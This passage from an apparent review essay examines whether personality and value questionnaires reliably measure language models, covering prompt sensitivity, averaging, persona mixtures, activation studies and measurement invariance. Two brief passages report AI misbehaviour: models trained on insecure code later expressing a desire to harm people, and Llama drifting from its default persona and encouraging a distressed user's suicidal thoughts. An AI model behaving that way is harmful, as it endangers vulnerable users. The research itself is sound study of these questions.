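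Most of that study used temperature 0, which rules out sampling as a source of variation. The team asked the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and 27 items on "dark" traits, such as narcissism, one after another in a single chat, and shuffled them into 250 orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3. Smaller models varied more.

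The order of the answer options also affects a model's answers, because a model may favour the first option in a list, or the label "1", whatever it stands for. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved the average answers of some small models by about a fifth of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

The answer format can also affect a model's answers, for example whether it has to reply with a number or with the text of an option. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, varied the format and the order of the options on 180 opinion questions, using five leading models of the time at temperature 0. For comparison, they calculated the standard deviation of average answers across 15 countries, which was .114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a point on the questions' four-point scale. Changes to the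 format or order often moved the models' answers by more than that.

Paraphrasing has less consistent effects. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) gave six models tasks such as deciding on a restaurant tip. Most results did not change under three other phrasings, but reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models. Value questionnaires may be more sensitive to wording than other tasks. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the standard deviation across five versions of the prompt was 9.3 per cent of the mean for the 40-item PVQ, or 0.37 points for a value with a mean rating of 4. It was 2.5 per cent or less for tasks in which models made decisions or chose actions that expressed a value.

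Negating a statement should reverse the answer, but a model may answer "I do not keep my cool" as if the "not" weren't there. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this early on in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*. They gave 17 models 693 statements from 39 questionnaires and asked for a yes or no to each. They then counted how many answers stayed the same when they changed the punctuation, the answer labels or the order of the options, and how many switched when they negated the statement. Most models did badly on negation.

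Some of the models in that study could hardly answer a questionnaire. Adding a single space after the final colon of the prompt cut Falcon-7B's share of valid answers from 100 per cent to 0. GPT-4, by contrast, gave the same answer 88 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the formatting change. Invalid answers are now much rarer. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave newer open models a questionnaire with a plain prompt, and only about 2 per cent of the responses were unusable.

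Shu and colleagues pointed out that they had measured consistency within an item, whereas alpha measures consistency between items. A new format that raises every rating by one point, for example, changes every answer but not alpha. Research on value surveys has mostly looked at one question at a time, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that earlier studies disregarded the correlations between questions. Those studies therefore can't show whether a change of format scatters the answers on a scale, which would lower alpha, or shifts them together, which would not.

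### Averaging and the Spearman–Brown formula

If one measurement has a reliability of ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n comparable measurements:

ρₙ = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the standardised formula for alpha with measurements in place of items. To find how many measurements are necessary for a target reliability ρ*, the researcher solves it for n:

n = ρ*(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − ρ*))

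Raising a reliability of .40 to .70 takes 3.5 times as many measurements, since .70 × .60 / (.40 × .30) = 3.5. Someone with a ten-item scale could write 25 more items of the same quality, or give the scale four times in comparable versions, which would bring the reliability to .73. A reliability of .90 would take 13.5 times as many measurements. Few people would fill in a questionnaire fourteen times, but running it that often on a language model takes little compute.

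The measurements are comparable if they all reflect the disposition equally strongly, have the same error variance, and have errors that are independent of each other. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If each error has a variance of σ² and any two errors correlate at c, the error variance of the average is

σ²(c + (1 − c)/n)

If the errors are independent, their correlation c is 0 and the error variance of the average shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Otherwise the variance can't fall below cσ². When a researcher repeats one prompt at temperature 0, the model gives the same answer with the same error each time, so c is 1 and the average of a thousand runs has the same error as a single run. At temperature 1, separate runs have independent sampling errors, but any error caused by the prompt recurs in every run.

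Suppose models' scores on a scale have a variance of 1, of which .40 comes from differences in disposition, .30 from models' different reactions to the answer format, and .30 from sampling. Averaging four runs with the same format reduces only the sampling part, to .075. The disposition's share of the variance rises from .40 to .40/.775, or .52, and more runs could not raise it above .57. Averaging one run in each of four different formats reduces both parts to .075, as long as a model's reaction to one format doesn't predict its reaction to another. The disposition's share is then .40/.55, or .73, as the formula predicts.

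A researcher who used only one format would see no sign of the problem. Repeated runs would correlate at .70, and the average of four runs would appear to have a reliability of .90, even though barely half of its variance came from the disposition.

Averaging also can't create differences between respondents, so if they are all repeated runs of one persona, the reliability stays at 0 for every n.

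### Instruction tuning and size

If low reliability is noise, models that understand the task better should have higher reliability. The best evidence for this comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who tested 18 models with 1,250 combinations of biography and wording. (A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, followed in 2025.) Six were base models, without instruction tuning, and each had an instruction-tuned counterpart of the same size. The table compares each base model's highest alpha on the five traits of the long IPIP-NEO with its counterpart's lowest.

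| Model | Highest alpha, base version | Lowest alpha, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | .67 | .84 |
| Llama 2 7B | .05 | .76 |
| Llama 2 13B | .07 | .87 |
| Llama 2 70B | .07 | .81 |
| Mistral 7B | .12 | .29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | .16 | .82 |

In every pair, the tuned model's worst scale was more consistent than the base model's best. All of the 12 tuned models except Mistral 7B Instruct passed .70 on all five traits and all three coefficients, and no base model did.

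Size made a difference only among tuned models. The lowest alpha rose from .75 to .95 between the 8-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter versions of Flan-PaLM, the tuned PaLM. For the three GPT models, it ranged from .88 (GPT-3.5) to .95 (GPT-4o). But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat had a lower minimum alpha than the 13-billion-parameter version.

These results fit the noise reading, in which instruction tuning removed noise from a disposition that the base model already had, but tuning may instead have taught the model to base its answers on the biography. If the base models had such a disposition, their scores for a trait should at least have correlated across the two personality tests. For the three Llama 2 base models, these correlations were close to 0, compared with .59 to about .8 for the tuned versions.

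Some of the base models' low alphas also don't look like noise hiding a real disposition. Llama 2 7B had an alpha of .04 for extraversion and a lambda-6 of .09, so answers to the other items barely predicted the answer to any given item, as one would expect if the answers were nearly random. If the .04 reflected a weak disposition, reaching .70 would take 56 times as many items, or 3,360, by the Spearman–Brown formula. But with 1,250 respondents, alpha would typically differ from 0 by about .04 even if every answer were random, so the model may have had no such disposition.

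PaLM 62B, on the other hand, had an alpha of −.55 for conscientiousness with a lambda-6 of .93. Both values are possible only if the other 59 items predicted, on average, about 95 per cent of an item's variance. Its answers were therefore systematic, but not in a way that matches how the scale is scored. A strong response bias could produce this pattern on a scale with many reverse-keyed items. Adding more items of the same kind would not have made this alpha positive.

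Serapio-García and colleagues also checked whether test scores matched the personality expressed in other text. They gave Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o 2,250 persona descriptions each, with every description requesting a trait at one of nine levels. The models took the IPIP-NEO and wrote social media posts under the same descriptions, and separate software rated the personality in the posts. Test scores correlated with these ratings at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

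The scores therefore contain information about more than questionnaire answers. But the comparison with people makes the models look better than it should, because the prompts created extreme differences in the trait, and larger differences produce higher correlations. The same adjectives shaped both the test answers and the posts. The result shows that a model can follow a description of an extremely talkative person in two different tasks, but not that it has its own level of extraversion that noise had obscured.

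### Averaging towards a wrong number

The main objection to treating low reliability as noise is that some of the instability is systematic, so averaging produces a stable but wrong number. For example, rewording the items will not remove a response bias that appears under every wording.

Even purely random errors can bias an average, because rating scales have ends. Suppose a model is disposed to answer 5 on a five-point scale, but picks an option at random in a fifth of its runs. Its average will settle at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6. A more erratic model with the same disposition would look more moderate, however often the researcher repeated the test. This complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models had both more extreme trait scores and less variable answers. They suggest that the ends of the scale may have limited the variation,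 but erratic answers could also have pulled the smaller models' averages towards the middle.

Option order can even reverse a finding. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how training on different mixtures of opinion texts changed models' agreement with survey statements. In most cases, reversing the order of the options reversed the direction of the change. The models may have learned to favour a label, such as "1", rather than the opinion next to it. Averaging a thousand runs with a single option order would have produced a very stable result whose sign depended on that order.

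### Modelling the systematic effects

A defender of the noise reading can reply that researchers can measure and remove systematic effects. The simplest method is counterbalancing. Song and colleagues gave the PVQ and the Big Five Inventory with the options in both orders, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the options in half of its samples. If a preference for the last option raises a rating from 4 to 4.5 in one order and lowers it to 3.5 in the other, the average is correct. But if a model always picks the last option, it answers 5 in one order and 1 in the other, so every item averages 3. Researchers should therefore report both the average and the difference between the two orders, or they may mistake a model that ignores the items for one with moderate opinions.

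Generalizability theory divides error by source, whereas classical test theory has a single error term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. In the earlier example, a researcher could estimate the contributions of .40, .30 and .30 by giving every model several formats and running each format more than once. Differences between runs of the same format would show the sampling error, and changes in the models' ranking from one format to another would show the format error. She would then know to add more formats rather than more runs.

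*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses this approach to calculate the reliability of scores averaged over any number of models and prompts. It treats the choice of model as a source of error, whereas researchers who compare models want to measure the differences between them. The paper distinguishes relative from absolute reliability. If letter labels raise every model's rating by half a point, the ranking of the models stays the same, so relative reliability is unaffected but absolute reliability falls. A researcher who compares a model's score with a human average needs absolute reliability.

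Researchers have to vary the prompt to estimate such effects. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) combines five versions of each of four parts of a prompt, including the wording of the item and the symbols for the options. This gives 625 (5⁴) prompts for one item and one persona, and lets the researchers measure how much the answers change when only one part is varied.

The reply works for influences that a researcher has thought to vary and that are clearly irrelevant to the disposition, but it doesn't guarantee that a disposition exists. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that using more prompts doesn't address whether a model answers from an inner "belief".

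It can also be unclear whether a change of format is irrelevant. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that the model valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues later also found that GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when they used a four-point scale without a neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. Averaging the two formats would give a weaker ranking that GPT-4o showed in neither. Whether the forced choices reveal a slight preference or create one depends on what the researcher means by a preference, so dividing the variance more finely cannot answer that question.

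## Low reliability as a mixture of simulated personas

A model's scores can also be unstable because it can enact many personas, and the prompt or chance selects which one answers. This explanation is known as persona superposition. Suppose a model answers an extraversion scale as a party-loving student in one run and as a solitary librarian in the next. Each persona might answer every item consistently, but the score would still jump between runs. Averaging the runs would be the right remedy for noise, but here it would give a moderate score that describes neither persona.

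### Role play and twenty questions

A base model learns to predict novels, interviews, forum posts and other text written by a huge number of people. To predict the next line of a dialogue, it has to predict what that particular speaker would say. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) therefore describe a chatbot as playing a character. The conversation so far usually fits many characters, and the model doesn't settle on one in advance. Its output reflects a distribution over all of them, which they call a superposition.

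Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model that agrees to think of an object doesn't choose one, and only makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones. They say that if the guesser gives up, sees the model's object and regenerates that last response, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the previous answers just as well. This could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. They add that a model could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. A model that reasons before it answers could settle on a character in the same way.

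A questionnaire works much like the game. If the model answers all the items in one chat, a 5 for "is outgoing, sociable" makes shy characters improbable, and the later answers should fit the sociable ones that remain. If each item gets its own chat, the model starts from the full range of characters every time.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the idea as an equation:

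p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the context, and z is the speaker's state, including her beliefs, emotions and goals. The model behaves as if it first sampled a speaker who fits the context and then sampled something this speaker would say.

A short persona prompt fits many different people. If a researcher describes a 34-year-old nurse and runs the prompt twice, the first run may produce a nurse who loves parties and the second a nurse who avoids them. Kang and colleagues say this is "not a model error", because the description never specified a single person. To get more answers from the first nurse, the researcher has to include that nurse's earlier answers in the context, because the model has no other record of them. Lin, however, warned that consistency with earlier answers in a chat is not evidence of a trait. Both points can be right, because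 the earlier answers may be all that makes the respondent the same person from one item to the next.

### Values that change with the context

The best-known evidence for this reading comes from Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues' *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023). They argue that each context induces a perspective with its own values, and that a model does not have values of its own as an individual does. They use "perspective" more broadly than "character", since a log file or a piece of code also has a perspective.

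The researchers gave GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, Schwartz's questionnaire for ten personal values and a 24-question survey of six cultural values. Before some questions, the model had a short conversation about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke. Other questions followed a Wikipedia paragraph about one of six kinds of music, or appeared in a different format, such as a configuration file or C++ code. None of these contexts was related to values. Each question had a fresh context. The researchers took the most probable answer and repeated the questionnaire with 50 random orders of the options.

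The conversation topic and the format significantly changed the average score for all ten personal values. The music paragraphs significantly changed all of them except power. The researchers compared these changes with changes in people using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest d in people was 0.53, for example for the increase in conformity between the ages of 20 and 28. The largest in GPT-3.5 was 5.86, for the difference in power scores between the chat and C++ formats.

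That comparison exaggerates the contrast because the standard deviation in human studies reflects differences between people, while here it reflects differences between option orders for a single model, which may be much smaller. A shift of half a point gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but a d of 5 if it is 0.1. Kovač and colleagues concede that the analogy between participants and option orders isn't perfect.

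They also avoided this problem by correlating the ten value scores in one context with the ten scores in another. A high correlation means that the model ranks its values similarly in both. Among young adults, the average correlation over eight years was .59. The correlations for GPT-3.5 ranged from .77 to .92 between music paragraphs, from .40 to .90 between conversation topics, and from .05 to .86 between formats. Replacing a paragraph about gospel with one about heavy metal therefore changed the model's priorities little, while using a C++ format reordered them substantially.

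But the C++ result may have little to do with personas. Over the 50 option orders, the median correlation between the chat and C++ formats was exactly 0. In C++, the model may often have picked the same letter for every question, ignoring the items rather than adopting a new set of values. That would give all ten values the same score, and the correlation between a flat profile and any other is undefined, which software may record as 0.

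The study also compared 16 models on a different question, how well a researcher can choose the perspective. For example, the prompts told the model that it was a person who attached extreme importance to certain values. The researchers rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the model's average score on the other values from its average on the requested ones. On Schwartz's questionnaire, this difference was between .52 and .68 for six models, including GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, and no higher than .20 for the others. The largest differences were .40 for the Big Five and .28 for the cultural values.

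The more capable models can therefore adopt quite different value profiles when asked. This doesn't show that they switch personas without being asked. The evidence for that is that irrelevant contexts affect their answers, but these could also be the random prompt effects that the noise reading describes.

### The comparison with quantum physics

Kovač and colleagues liken a model to a particle in a superposition of states. Measuring the particle collapses it into one state, and prompting the model induces one perspective. The comparison is a reminder that an answer need not have existed before someone asked the question, just as a model playing twenty questions need not have chosen an object in advance. It also makes clear that no way of asking is neutral, because a questionnaire is itself a context and may favour some personas over others.

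The superposition analogy is misleading in other respects. Quantum states combine through amplitudes, which can cancel each other out, whereas the personas in Kang's equation contribute ordinary probabilities, which only add. "Mixture" is therefore a better word than "superposition". Measuring a particle also changes it, but giving a model a questionnaire doesn't change its weights, so the next fresh context starts from the same mixture. Within a single chat, each answer narrows the range of characters, but usually only a little.

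Talk of collapse also hides a disagreement about what selects the persona. Kovač and colleagues say the prompt does, so the same prompt should bring out the same perspective each time. Shanahan and colleagues say the random choice of each token also plays a part, so the persona can differ between runs of the same prompt.

At temperature 0, the model's answers may not match any single persona. Suppose a context fits three personas equally well. Anna agrees only with items 1 and 2, Ben only with items 1 and 3, and Carla only with items 2 and 3. Two of the three agree with each item, so "agree" is always the most probable answer. At temperature 0, with each item in a fresh context, the model therefore agrees with all three items, which none of the personas would do.

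### What alpha should be

The persona reading makes definite predictions about alpha, which depend on how long each persona stays. Take a ten-item scale on which all the items are forward-keyed or already recoded. The rating of item i is

Xᵢ = m + Pᵢ + eᵢ

where m is the average rating, Pᵢ is the effect of whichever persona answers item i, and eᵢ is an independent random error. As in the earlier example, in which a researcher tested one model with many personas and then with one, P and the error each have a variance of 1. Each persona is coherent, in the sense that its effect would be the same on all ten items. Since the errors are independent, two items can vary together only through the personas:

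Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = Cov(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)

If the model draws a new persona for each administration and keeps it for the whole questionnaire, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are always equal and their covariance is 1. If it draws a new persona for every item, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are independent and their covariance is 0. If it uses the same persona in every administration, P never changes and the covariance is also 0.

| Who answers | Variance of each item | Covariance of two items | Variance of the total | Alpha |
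|---|---|---|---|---|
| One persona per administration | 2 | 1 | 110 | .91 |
| A new persona for every item | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| The same persona every time | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first and last rows repeat the earlier example. In the middle row, which matters most for this reading, every persona is as coherent as before, but each answers only one item, so their coherence cannot be seen in the data. An alpha of 0 therefore does not rule out coherent personas.

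Alpha also can't distinguish a model that adopts a different persona for every item from one that keeps the same persona throughout. A researcher can tell them apart by the item variances, which are twice as large when the persona changes, but only if she knows how much one persona's answers vary. She could estimate that by describing a character in great detail and running the prompt repeatedly.

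A new persona for every item is even harder to distinguish from plain noise. If every item has a fresh context and the prompt never changes, the model has a fixed probability of giving each answer to each item. A mixture of coherent introverts and extraverts could produce the same probabilities as a single erratic character, and their tables of answers would then be statistically identical, however many runs the researcher collected. If the personas exist, the researcher can detect their coherence only when several items share a context.

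Even in a shared context, a persona might last for only part of the questionnaire. Suppose that the same persona answers any two items with probability q, and that independently drawn personas answer them otherwise. The items' covariance is then q and their correlation is q/2. Ten items need a mean correlation of .19 for an alpha of .70, so q has to be only about .38. Alpha could therefore reach .70 even if different personas answered the two items in most pairs.

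Some of Sühr's results fit this account. Even without persona prompts, setting a different first answer in each chat gave all three models an alpha of at least .65. The first answer may have narrowed the range of characters, as the account predicts. But a model that tended to repeat the first number could produce the same result if nobody recoded the reverse-keyed items.

### Stability with and without a role

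Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested directly whether models stay in character. They gave the 40-item PVQ to 21 models from six families after short conversations on the same five topics as before. Another copy of the model played the human user. They asked each item separately after the same conversation, so the model never saw its other answers.

The researchers measured two kinds of stability. *Rank-order stability* compares respondents on one value. If Gandalf values benevolence more than Sauron does after a conversation about chess, he should still do so after a joke. *Ipsative stability* compares the values of one respondent. If Gandalf puts benevolence above power in one context, he should do the same in the next. Both are calculated as correlations between pairs of conversation topics, averaged over all pairs.

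In the tests of rank-order stability, the models played 60 characters from Tolkien's novels and 50 well-known people, such as Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct was the most stable, at .43 for the fictional characters and .50 for the real people. Qwen-72B reached .24 and .46. In long-term studies of people, stability was .57 for children followed from about age 10 to 12 and .66 for adults followed from 20 to 28. Kovač and colleagues note that this comparison favours the models, because the people had years to change, while only the conversation changed for the models.

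Without a role, the best models were much more stable. Ipsative stability was .84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and .73 for Qwen-72B, compared with .66 for the children and .59 for the adults. It was .17 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and .47 for its chat version. Every tuned model had higher ipsative stability than its base version. A broad mixture of personas could explain the base models' low values, but so could nearly random answers.

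When Mixtral played Tolkien's characters, rank-order stability fell from .42 after three messages to about .16 after 43, while ipsative stability hardly changed. This happened because the characters became more alike, as their value profiles moved towards the one Mixtral has when it plays no role. The low rank-order stability in long conversations was therefore largely due to the assigned roles weakening, rather than to one random persona replacing another.

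This would lower alpha too. If a long conversation removes 70 per cent of each character's distance from the default, the variance of the persona effect in the ten-item example drops from 1 to 0.09, and alpha drops from .91 to .47. Alpha drops because the respondents differ less, while the noise in their answers stays the same.

The study also tested whether the characters' values matched their behaviour. Each character met a series of beggars and chose how many coins to give them. In the more stable models, characters with higher benevolence scores gave more, as a coherent persona would, but even for Mixtral the correlation was below .3. If each persona is coherent, it seems to be more coherent within the questionnaire than between the questionnaire and other tasks. All 21 models date from early 2024 or before, so newer ones may do better.

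### A single default persona

The main objection to the persona reading is that users usually meet an assistant and rarely a broad mixture of personas. Mixtral's .84 suggests that an assistant's priorities can be fairly steady. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models and acknowledged that developers train chatbots to have a friendly, polite persona. Kang and colleagues, who favour the mixture account for base models, think that instruction tuning makes a model's personality largely independent of context. If so, an instruction-tuned model has roughly one persona, which might have traits.

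In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They consider it risky to attribute values or goals to the model itself, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel.

Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from cases where training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests have later produced text expressing a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that a programmer who plants vulnerabilities is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training changes what kind of character the Assistant is. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the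 same code no longer implies malice, and the model does not become malicious in general. A single change in character thus affects many unrelated behaviours, much as a change in a latent trait would. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

### Measurements inside the models

Other research has looked for personas in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Chen and colleagues, in their work on "persona vectors", found that character traits can correspond to directions in the space of activations. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that adjusting the activations along such a direction changes the trait in the model's output, and that post-training can push a model along it, sometimes unexpectedly.

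Lu and colleagues mapped a much larger set of characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards. For each role, they wrote five prompts and asked 240 questions with each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses. Another language model judged whether each response expressed the role. They averaged the activations over the responses that did to give each role a point in the space, and located the default Assistant in the same way.

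They then used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the main dimensions on which the roles differ. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the differences, depending on the model. The largest was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The Assistant was only 3 per cent of the range from the far end of this dimension. On the other nine dimensions they checked, it was closer to the middle.

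The base version of Gemma had almost the same dimensions when it processed the same responses, which suggests that the dimensions come from pretraining rather than post-training. When the researchers pushed the models' activations away from the Assistant as they responded, the models became more willing to identify fully as another character, so the direction affects behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

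Lu and colleagues conclude, however, that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant, its default persona. The models stayed close to it when answering coding and practical questions, but drifted away in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Personality questionnaires could also cause some drift, since they ask a model to describe itself.

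These measurements are good evidence that a default persona exists in the activations and influences what the model writes, but much weaker evidence of a trait such as extraversion. The main dimension reflects how much a character resembles an assistant, which is not one of the Big Five. Together, the dimensions accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and the researchers think much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

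### Whether a stable default would meet the assumption

A stable Assistant persona would weaken the third premise of the argument against the threshold, that language models have no trait behind their answers. Marks and colleagues could accept that the underlying model has no personality and still hold that the Assistant has one. A questionnaire score would then describe the Assistant while the conversation keeps the model in that role, but would not predict how the same model behaves when playing Gandalf.

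But stability alone would not produce an alpha above .7. If one perfectly stable Assistant answers every time, repeated runs correspond to the last row of the table, where alpha is 0, or undefined if the answers never vary. A high alpha requires consistent differences between respondents, and the more firmly post-training fixes the persona, the less the runs differ. Alpha can be high for default personas only if the respondents are different models.

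A trait also has to exist apart from the answers and cause them to differ. Default personas could meet the first requirement. Lu and colleagues found that the traits closest to the Assistant included "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma, "pensive" and "meticulous" in Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" in Llama. These differences are present in the activations whether or not anyone gives the models a questionnaire.

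The causal part is harder to establish. A researcher would need to show, across many models, that an Assistant whose activations are closer to "sociable" also rates extraversion items higher and reverse-keyed items lower. She couldn't compare raw activations, because each model has its own coordinates, but she could compare each Assistant's position relative to the other characters in the same model. She could then test whether that position affects the answers by changing it artificially and repeating the questionnaire.

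The questionnaire evidence is discouraging so far. Meyer's models all answered in their default state, and most of the variance in their personality answers came from response bias. Each model may have had a stable default persona, but differences between the personas explained little of the variation in their answers.

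## Low reliability as evidence that there is no construct

A model's answers could also be inconsistent because they don't reflect any disposition, either the model's own or a character's. If a language model has nothing that corresponds to "extraversion", there is no reason to expect its answers to twelve extraversion items to agree, and neither averaging the runs nor fixing the persona would help.

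Critics who say that low reliability shows there is no construct may mean one of three things. Some mean that models lack the human trait, so they don't differ in anything that affects their answers the way extraversion affects people's. Others mean that the answers reflect a different trait, which the questionnaire has no scale for. The broadest claim is that models have no stable property of any kind behind their answers. That would rule out human traits too, but a model without human traits could still have traits of its own.

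A low alpha supports none of these claims by itself. In the one-factor model, the covariance of two items is λᵢλⱼVar(ξ). This would be 0 if there were no trait, but also if the trait existed and these items didn't measure it, or if every respondent had the same amount of it. Alpha would be near 0 in each case. Researchers who argue that there is no construct therefore usually first ask whether the test works for models as it does for people.

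### Measurement invariance

Suppose that a person and a language model are equally extraverted. If an extraversion item works the same way for both, they should have the same chance of giving each answer. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that William Meredith, a psychometrician, published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, y for a level of the trait ξ, and g for the respondent's group. F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of an answer at or below each point on the scale. The equation has to hold for every answer, every level of the trait and every group. If a researcher already knows how extraverted a respondent is, learning that it is a language model should not change what she expects it to answer.

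In the earlier example, "is outgoing, sociable" had an intercept of 3.4 and a loading of 0.8 for people. Suppose the loading is the same for models but the intercept is 4.0, because post-training has made them agree with friendly-sounding statements. A model of average extraversion will then answer 4.0 on average, and a researcher who applies the human values will place it 0.75 standard deviations above the human mean. If the intercept is the same but the loading is only 0.2, a model two standard deviations above the mean will answer 3.8 on average and appear only half a standard deviation above it.

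Researchers usually test invariance by fitting the same factor model to both groups and comparing the estimates. One weaker form, metric invariance, requires equal loadings but allows the intercepts and errors to differ. It is enough for comparing how strongly a trait relates to something else in each group, but not for comparing the groups' averages.

Alpha doesn't help check any of this, because it ignores intercepts and can be identical in two groups with very different loadings. The four-item scale with loadings of .9, .9, .3 and .3 had an alpha of .66. If the loadings for models were .3, .3, .9 and .9, alpha would still be .66, although the best items for people would be the worst ones for models. A model sample could therefore match the human alpha to two decimal places and still fail every test of invariance.

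When invariance fails, a researcher can't treat equal scores as equal amounts of the trait. Sühr and colleagues explain that either the test is flawed for one of the groups or the construct differs between them, if it exists in both. The failure alone doesn't show which is true. Invariance can also fail between groups of people, for instance when a word means something different in another culture, and nobody infers from this that people in that culture have no personality.

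Passing the invariance test wouldn't show that a model has the trait either, because a model that had learned exactly how people fill in questionnaires could reproduce their loadings and intercepts without having it. If the respondents don't differ in the trait at all, nobody can estimate its loadings, so nobody can test invariance.

Invariance may also fail between language models. Sühr and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions would raise its average score, but it would be absurd to say that this had raised its general intelligence. Personality tests could have the same problem. A model trained to deny having feelings may reject "I worry about things", while another model with the same disposition, if there is one, agrees with it.

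### The "ontological error"

In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues compare giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean it had died. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without first validating the test for models.

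They give two main reasons. One is that a test's makers choose and calibrate its items using a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that doesn't include language models. The other is that the trait itself is an abstraction from human life. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by studying how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and human behaviour depends on having a body and living among others. Even if models' factor loadings matched those of humans, the five traits might not be the useful ones for describing models.

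Sühr and colleagues also complain that many studies run almost no risk of refuting the idea that models have personalities. Researchers call a model's personality human-like if its average scores are close to the human averages, and different if they are far away. Sühr and colleagues contrast this with the history of working memory. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that it was distinct from short-term memory, and they needed decades of experiments to show that the two were related but separate.

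This is a good argument against most published personality profiles of language models, but "ontological error" is too strong a term. People know that a robot arm has no pulse because they know what a pulse is and how robots work. Nobody has comparable knowledge about whether a model can have something like agreeableness. Sühr and colleagues accept that no one can prove that models lack personality. Their argument shows that researchers haven't justified the claim that models have human traits, but the claim could still be true. They suggest only that some human dimensions, such as anxiety, may turn out to be meaningless for models, and they want researchers to look for new dimensions on which models differ.

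Lin proposes a middle position, in which researchers could look for a "computational analog" of anxiety in language models. Anxiety in people presupposes a sense of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that models have these. The analog would play the same role in a theory of models as anxiety does in a theory of people, but work by a different mechanism. It might, for example, be an internal state that makes a model expect bad outcomes across many tasks. This approach makes the question easier to investigate, but it also means that a high score on a human anxiety scale has no agreed meaning until someone finds such a state and links it to the score.

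Sühr and colleagues illustrate the failure of invariance with a single item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait accounted for about 36 per cent of the variance in the answers. They then ran GPT-4 through the BFI-2 a hundred times at temperature 1, removed 18 items whose answers never varied, and analysed the rest. The item's loading on open-mindedness was .25, or 6 per cent of the variance, and it loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (.24). They conclude that the item is useless for measuring GPT-4's personality, whether the item is at fault or the trait is missing.

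The example is weaker evidence than it looks. With 42 items and 100 runs, random answers would typically produce loadings of about .2, positive or negative, so .25 is close to chance. Near-chance loadings would also be expected if GPT-4 had a definite level of open-mindedness, because that level would be the same in every run. The team acknowledges that treating a model as a population is open to dispute, and reports that invariance also failed with persona prompts.

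### Four hundred runs of one model

Peereboom and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal article 2025) met the same difficulty on a larger scale. They compared 365 people with 399 runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 of GPT-4 and 401 of GPT-4 Turbo. They used the HEXACO-60 and the 42-item Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which covers traits such as sadistic cruelty and a sense of entitlement. The latter was published in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, so neither model could have memorised it.

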